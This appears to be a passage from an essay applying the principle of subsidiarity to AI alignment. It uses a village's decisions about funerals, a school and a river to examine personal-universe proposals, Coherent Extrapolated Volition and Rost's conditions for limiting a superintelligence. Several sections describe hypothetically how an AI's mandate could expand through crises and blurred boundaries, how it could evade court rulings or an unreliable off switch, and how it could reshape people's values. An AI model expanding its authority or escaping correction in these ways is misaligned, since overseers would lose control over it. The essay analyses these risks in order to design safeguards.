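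The political theorist Colin Rowe has a different way of choosing between groups, which Da Silva and Weinstock summarize. To get authority over a subject, a group must show that it requires that authority to meet specified needs, and that its members have an active, shared conception of the subject. The congregation certainly has such a conception of funeral prayers, but the village may not. Rowe offers these conditions as a replacement for subsidiarity, because the group that meets them need not be the closest one. They could also be used to break ties between equally local groups.

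Groups can also bargain. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering, so he starts recycling and she stops dropping litter. Similarly, the village might accept coffins for the congregation's members if the congregation agreed to follow the village's rules on where graves go.

A government may also present itself as the community whose values count. According to *Positive Alignment*, Chinese law requires generative AI to align with core socialist values as the Communist Party sets them. Because a country is local compared with the world, subsidiarity would require a worldwide body to justify overriding it, but would also require the country to justify overriding its own villages.

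### One universe per person

The smallest possible extrapolation base is a single person. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) divides aligning AI with human values into three problems: learning each person's values, combining them, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that somebody will solve the first. He thinks the second is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposes to avoid it.

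Each person would live in a simulated universe that a superintelligent AI continually adjusted to that person's idealized values. The universe could be dangerous or unfair if its owner liked it that way, and the owner could live in it as a king or a slave. An undo button would let owners reverse choices they regretted. The other inhabitants could be characters without consciousness. Under the local default, each person would be a level and would pass the sufficiency test on almost everything, because their choices would affect nobody else.

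A top level would remain, since a superintelligence would have to run the physical world and divide resources among the simulated universes. Yampolskiy lists this as a concern, along with people who might try to sabotage other people's universes. He counts it as an advantage that an AI's failure would damage only its own universe, but that can't be true of the system that runs them all.

Many wishes also concern other real people. A widow who wants her neighbours to wash her husband's body doesn't want imitations of them to do it. Yampolskiy would let people visit one another's universes, or share one if they accepted a common set of values, with a "divorce" option for those who changed their minds. He concedes that a shared universe would suit each of them less well. If all 800 villagers shared one universe, they would again have to agree about funerals.

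Infants are a problem for any design that starts from individuals. Yudkowsky suspects that an infant's wishes, extrapolated on their own, might not include growing into an ordinary adult, since that expectation comes from genes and parents, not the infant's mind. He raises similar doubts about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. Someone else's wishes have to count on their behalf, so at least some decisions about a person belong to a family or a larger group.

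Follesdal prefers theories in which subsidiarity applies "all the way down" to the individual. Da Silva replies that the principle can serve individuals without treating each one as a level. He seems right about funerals, since people hold them for one another.

### The AI as judge of the level

The procedure leaves much to the scorer's judgment. An AI that scores the village too low gets a wider mandate, and it can do so by honest mistake as easily as out of ambition. Da Silva quotes the political theorist Victor Muñiz-Fraticelli, who holds that subsidiarity can govern only a political order "in which ultimate arbitral authority is settled". The five steps cannot determine who judges, because completing step 4 already requires a judge.

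A score also depends on whose standards the AI uses. The village's school might score 0.95 by the village's idealized standards but only 0.60 by the region's. If the pass mark is 0.75, the village would keep control of the school under its own standards and lose it under the region's. An AI that always used the lower level's standards would hardly ever move a decision up, while one that always used the higher level's would move up far too many.

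As a compromise based on the proposed rule about aims, the AI could judge effects inside the village by the village's standards and effects on outsiders by the outsiders' standards. Somebody would still have to weigh the two when they conflicted.

Designers could at least have one system extrapolate the village's values and another score the levels. The second should come from a different developer, because two copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes. People from the village and the region could hear appeals together. Every move to a higher level could expire after a few years unless somebody made the case for it again.

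A local default differs from CEV in that the AI must give its reasons, because otherwise the villagers could not appeal. Yudkowsky guesses that if CEV argued with people or displayed its reasoning, it would hurt them, because they would start consulting it instead of working out their own philosophies. He wants it to "shut up and help". His argument has some force for a few background rules that resemble laws of nature, but much less when an AI takes a school away from villagers who think they are teaching their children well.

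Yudkowsky's advice about everyday life fits the village better. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he writes, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering. He doesn't extend this rule to superintelligent machines, but he says that nobody should trust a system until they see that it works better than they do. Until an AI has passed that test at scoring levels, the living villagers should be able to refuse any move justified only by the claim that they would agree if they knew more. They could not have the same veto over the river, because the result also affects the households downstream.

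## A superintelligent top level that decides everything better

Suppose an AI passes that test and also turns out to be better than the villagers at running schools, rivers and burial grounds. Subsidiarity moves a decision up when the lower level can't handle it, and every village looks incapable beside such a system. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost, who directs an organization that studies how to govern advanced AI, asks whether people could give a superintelligence a limited job and keep it to that job.

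### Six conditions and a favourable case

Rost takes six conditions from political theory and AI safety research. Failing any one of them is enough to sink a proposal.

| Condition | What it requires | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A right to govern, which superior skill alone doesn't give | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | It explains its decisions and faces sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
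| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can contest and control its power | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels have shown they can't, and its scope stays limited | Fails, but better institutions might fix this |
| Resilience | Everything else keeps working if it breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might fix this |

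These results assume favourable conditions. The superintelligence has one defined task, such as watching for catastrophic risks or checking that states keep a treaty. National, regional and local bodies keep every power not expressly transferred to it. People can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job, so the failures don't come from it pursuing other goals.

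Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Legislators know less about money than central bankers do, but they can see whether prices are rising, question the bank's governor and appoint somebody else next time. If the governor explains a decision badly, the other checks still work. People would have to understand a superintelligence's reasoning to accept, question or contest it, and because they couldn't, these checks would all fail together.

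### How a limited mandate grows

Subsidiarity fails for a different reason. It allows a superintelligence to take on problems that lower levels can't solve, but the set of those problems has to be kept from growing. Rost requires "demonstrated incapacity" at the lower levels before a task moves up. If the system is better than every human institution at nearly everything, this condition is "trivially satisfied" for more and more problems.

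The AI's mandate can grow in three ways. The first is that people extend it voluntarily. After the AI shares out the river well, the council votes to give it control of the school, and a few years later the burial ground. Each vote is democratic, but together they leave the council with almost nothing to do. Rost proposes a constitution that makes such transfers difficult.

A crisis can also extend the top-level AI's power. If a fever breaks out, the AI might close the school and take over burials without the authority to do so. People approve afterwards because this saves lives. The remedy is to write the rules for emergencies before one happens.

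The last way is through boundaries that nobody can draw sharply. An AI responsible for preventing epidemics has a reason to look at wells, therefore at graves, and therefore at funerals. The more connections it can find, the wider its task becomes. Rost wants an independent body to decide where the boundary lies.

Rost still classes the limit on scope as a problem that good design might solve, because courts already rule on whether a public body has exceeded its powers. By contrast, nobody knows what it would mean to justify a decision to citizens who can't follow the reasoning. Rome's dictators show how a simple limit can work. The Senate could appoint one in an emergency for at most six months, a limit anyone could check. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Similarly, a judge could notice that an AI had started planning funerals even if the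 judge didn't understand how it planned them.

That is a good reason to be hopeful about the first two mechanisms, but less so about the third. A judge deciding whether a new rule about graves is necessary to stop an epidemic may have to rely on the AI's word. Somebody also has to enforce the ruling on a system that could probably evade it, so a court can keep the mandate small only if the off switch works. Rost accepts that this depends on corrigibility, which nobody has solved at that level of capability.

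### A score of 0.99 on every row

Whether incapacity is so easy to show depends on the test. Suppose the top level in the numerical example is now a superintelligence that scores 0.99 on all four decisions, including burial. It knows what each village values and can act on that, so unlike an AI with a worldwide base, it doesn't have to wait for humankind to agree about funerals.

If each decision goes to the level with the highest score, the top level gets all four. Under the two-part test with a pass mark of 0.75, the village keeps its funerals and its school, the region keeps the river, and the top level keeps only the laboratory it already had. Villagers don't get worse at burying their dead when a machine can do it better. Incapacity is trivial to show only if it means doing worse than the best available alternative.

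But the result depends on the pass mark staying where it is.

| Pass mark | Burial | School | River | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Village | Village | Region | Top |
| 0.85 | Village | Region | Region | Top |
| 0.90 | Village | Top | Top | Top |
| 0.95 | Top | Top | Top | Top |

With the original scores, a pass mark of 0.95 would have done much less harm. No level could have met it, so each decision would have gone to the level that came closest, which was the village for burial and the region for the school and the river. Once one level can meet any standard, setting an unrealistic standard gives that level every decision.

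The mark that counts as good enough would probably rise even if nobody set out to raise it. Parents who have seen what the AI can do for a school are likely to stop accepting 0.80. Something similar has happened in Canada, where the Supreme Court asks whether the provinces are unable to deal with a problem before it lets the federal government step in on grounds of national concern. According to *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* (Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, 2015), this test has justified further centralization, even though it appears to protect the provinces.

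In *Making Sense of Subsidiarity*, ten economists (Begg, Cremer and colleagues, 1993) explain why such drift is hard to prevent. No constitution can foresee every new question, so levels of government bargain over powers as questions arise. The European Commission could routinely propose laws, while member states had no comparably routine way to reserve a subject for themselves. The economists think this may have shifted power to the Commission. A superintelligence that could propose a transfer of powers every day would have the same advantage over a council that meets once a month.

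Nothing in the two-part test keeps the pass mark from rising, so other rules have to. Designers could fix the mark before anyone knows what the AI would score. They could also state it as a result, such as every child being able to read by the age of ten, instead of as a share of the best possible outcome. Only the village should be able to raise the mark for its own affairs, and the village could also have the right to reserve subjects for itself. The "scale or effects" clause from the EU treaty would help too.

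Villagers who want to hand decisions to the top level can still do so, and perhaps they should be able to. If these transfers also expired after a few years, the next generation would at least get to decide again.

### An AI that makes villages more able

The same AI could raise the village's scores instead of taking over its decisions. It could train the teacher, teach the council about the river and point out arguments that nobody had considered. If the school's score rose from 0.80 to 0.92, the village would keep control of the school even with a pass mark of 0.90. An AI that can decide better than any village should also be able to help nearly any village reach the pass mark.

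This suggests judging a village by how well it decides with the help that the higher level owes it. The AI couldn't claim that the village had failed unless the AI had offered that help and the village still fell short. It would then be hard to show that a village was incapable, except in cases like the river and the laboratory, where no amount of teaching would fix the problem.

The duty to help in the encyclicals supports this view, as do much older traditions. Follesdal writes that in Ganda society, in what is now Uganda, before the fourteenth century, the chief's role was to help the tribes achieve their own good without taking over their responsibilities. A dissatisfied tribal head could withdraw from the chief's jurisdiction. Follesdal also recounts a story in which the Prophet Muhammad helped a beggar to support himself instead of just giving him money. An essay in E-International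 Relations argues more generally that subsidiarity requires those with power to use it to develop smaller units' capacity to govern themselves.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, warn that centralization can weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills. If the AI is going to decide about the river anyway, few villagers will bother to learn how the river works. The village's score then falls, which gives the AI better grounds for taking over. If the AI helps but the village keeps deciding, the village may improve, because the villagers have a use for what they learn.

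Advice can also turn into command. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but not to let it determine the sentence. Rost thinks this distinction works while judges can still form their own opinion, but questions whether it would hold if the gap in ability were much larger. A council that approves whatever the AI recommends is only formally making the decision. Advisers from several developers would give the council alternatives to choose between, and having to write its own reasons would show the council whether it had any. If the help is working, the village should need less of it over time.

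### Which reasons for deciding locally survive

People usually give five reasons for leaving decisions to a community: it knows local conditions, it knows what its members want, it governs itself, it is safer from domination, and its mistakes do limited damage. An AI that knew the community better than the community knows itself would remove only some of these reasons.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument from local knowledge, which is that no central authority could gather all the scattered facts people use in their daily decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI changes this by writing down knowledge that people used to carry in their heads, and by letting a central office process far more of it. They predict larger firms and less freedom for local managers, and find that the early evidence largely fits. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb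 attributes the shift to headquarters now being able to get the knowledge without leaving the decision to the person who has it.

Acemoglu (2023) considers how Hayek's argument applies to AI, quoting Hayek's remark that the knowledge he meant "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". If Hayek is right, even an extremely powerful language model couldn't gather that knowledge. That may well be true of current systems, but it doesn't make local knowledge a reason for subsidiarity here, because the question is what happens once an AI does know that the gravedigger avoids the north corner after rain.

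Losing this reason also weakens people's bargaining position, because a ruler who needs their knowledge has to give them some incentive to share it. Begg and colleagues recall that Soviet factory managers held back because a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the following year. Local authorities that don't trust the central government likewise hide from it how much tax they could raise. Villagers can't bargain this way with an AI that already understands them completely, because they have no knowledge left to withhold.

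Differences in what places want are a weaker reason for local control than they first seem. A central authority can treat places differently, using local polls, regional grants and pilot projects, so in principle it can copy any policy that a locality would have chosen. The economists ask why Toulouse should run its own buses when the Paris transport authority could hire the same staff and follow the same timetable. They answer that the Paris authority would be less likely to want what Toulouse's residents want. The mayor of Toulouse meets the passengers and needs their votes, while officials in the capital have many other people to please. The report concludes that accountability is the basic advantage of local government, and that localities would gain nothing from governing themselves if the centre were fully responsive to everyone.

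A superintelligence that cared about each village as much as the village did would meet that condition. But it might also match what people get to what they want by changing what they want. If it runs the school, it helps to form the values that it will later extrapolate. After thirty years, the villagers could be very happy with how the AI conducts funerals because it raised them to like funerals done that way. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli hold that people have an interest in controlling the institutions that shape their values, and in how fast those institutions change. So a good match counts in the AI's favour only if the villagers had enough control over how they came to want what they get.

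Protection from domination becomes a more important reason for subsidiarity as the AI becomes more capable. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices, whether or not anyone uses it. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this definition to a superintelligence that wishes people well. Sparrow concludes that "benevolence is not enough", because people would be like pets, who remain under their owners' power even when the owners are kind.

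A rule of subsidiarity doesn't remove this kind of power. If the superintelligence could take over the graveyard whenever it liked, the village would keep its funerals only as long as the superintelligence allowed it. The usual way to escape such power is to leave, as the Ganda tribes could, but people would have nowhere to go if one system covered the whole world. Villages would be safer if something outside the AI restrained it. Rost suggests several superintelligent systems that check one another. No single system would then have unlimited power, though they might still cooperate against the villages.

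Suppose 10,000 villages decide separately, each with a 20% chance of a serious mistake, while a single superintelligence has a 1% chance of a mistake that affects them all. On average, 2,000 villages would suffer from their own mistakes, and 100 would suffer from the superintelligence's. Deciding separately therefore does less damage only if a mistake is more than twenty times as bad for each village when all of them fail together as when it fails alone. That is implausible for a decision about burial plots, but quite plausible for an error that nobody can reverse, or one that leaves no unaffected village to notice it or send help.

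Local experiments become less useful for the same reason. A superintelligence could run its own trials and learn more from them than villages do from each other. But if it has misunderstood what people value, it will judge every trial by the same wrong standard. Villages would protect against this only if they used different AI systems.

### Protecting communities or promoting persons

The remaining reason is self-government, and how much it counts depends on whom subsidiarity is meant to serve. Follesdal compares seven theories of subsidiarity by how far they protect communities from interference and how far they promote the interests of individuals. An early theory that protects communities comes from Johannes Althusius, a German Calvinist who published his main work in 1603. In his theory, smaller associations form the larger one by covenant, and the centre coordinates them with their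 consent. Theories that promote individuals' interests give a community power only as far as that is good for people.

Under an immunity-protecting theory, even a superintelligence that scores 0.99 must stay out. But the same theory would also protect a village that forbids a widow to speak at her husband's funeral. Follesdal objects that these theories address only tyranny from outside and lack "quality control" over how local authorities treat people. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli point out that South Africa's defenders of apartheid long relied on this tradition. The state itself, however, had drawn up the "homelands", and black South Africans had not chosen them. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli also cite James Madison's argument that a majority can oppress people more easily in a small community, where fewer rival groups stand in its way.

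Follesdal finds the person-promoting theories easier to justify but admits that they give subsidiarity weaker support. That weakness matters much more when the top level is a superintelligence. If the AI would give every villager better lessons, cleaner water and the funeral they want, then under a theory that counted only those benefits, it should decide everything. The presumption in favor of the village holds only if people also have an interest in making the decisions themselves.

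It is reasonable to think that people have an interest in making their own decisions, even when an AI would decide better. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli name two such interests, avoiding domination and controlling the institutions that form one's values, and better results from the AI satisfy neither. This defence of the village is narrower than Althusius would want. The widow has the same interest in having a say, so the defence doesn't protect the council from her, and it allows an outside authority to step in on her behalf.

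### Is it self-government if the values are one's own?

An AI that acted on the villagers' idealized values might seem to satisfy their interest in deciding, because it would be carrying out their own will. Voting gives each villager very little control, since each has one vote in 800 and may well lose. The AI would consider every villager's wishes on every decision, including those of people too shy or busy to attend meetings.

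Rost considers the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, which seems to support this view. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have. An AI that moves the graves because the villagers want clean water does that. The villagers needn't understand its calculations, but they have to be able to judge its record for themselves. Rost doubts that they could, because a superintelligence changes the circumstances in which people would judge it and can influence the measures they would use.

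Idealized values make this harder still. Part of the AI's record would be forecasts of what the villagers would think after years of reflection. They haven't done that reflection, so nothing in their experience could show that a forecast was wrong.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas offers a different standard, under which law is legitimate only if it comes out of discussion among free and equal citizens. By that standard, a correct prediction of what a village meeting would decide can't replace the meeting. Barber's version of subsidiarity leads to the same conclusion, since it requires that people be able to take part in decisions that affect them.

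Suppose the villagers hear about the well, argue about it for a month, and vote to leave the graves alone and pipe water from another spring. The AI predicts that with five more years of thought they would have moved the graves, so it moves them. The values it acts on may be theirs, but the villagers haven't governed themselves, because their decision made no difference.

It would be different if the villagers had voted to let the AI run the burial ground according to its best estimate of their considered wishes, and could end the arrangement with another vote. They would then be governing themselves, much as voters do when their parliament leaves interest rates to a central bank. Living people have to cast that vote, because consent that the AI inferred from their idealized values would be only another forecast. They must also be able to take the burial ground back even when the AI predicts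 that they will regret it.
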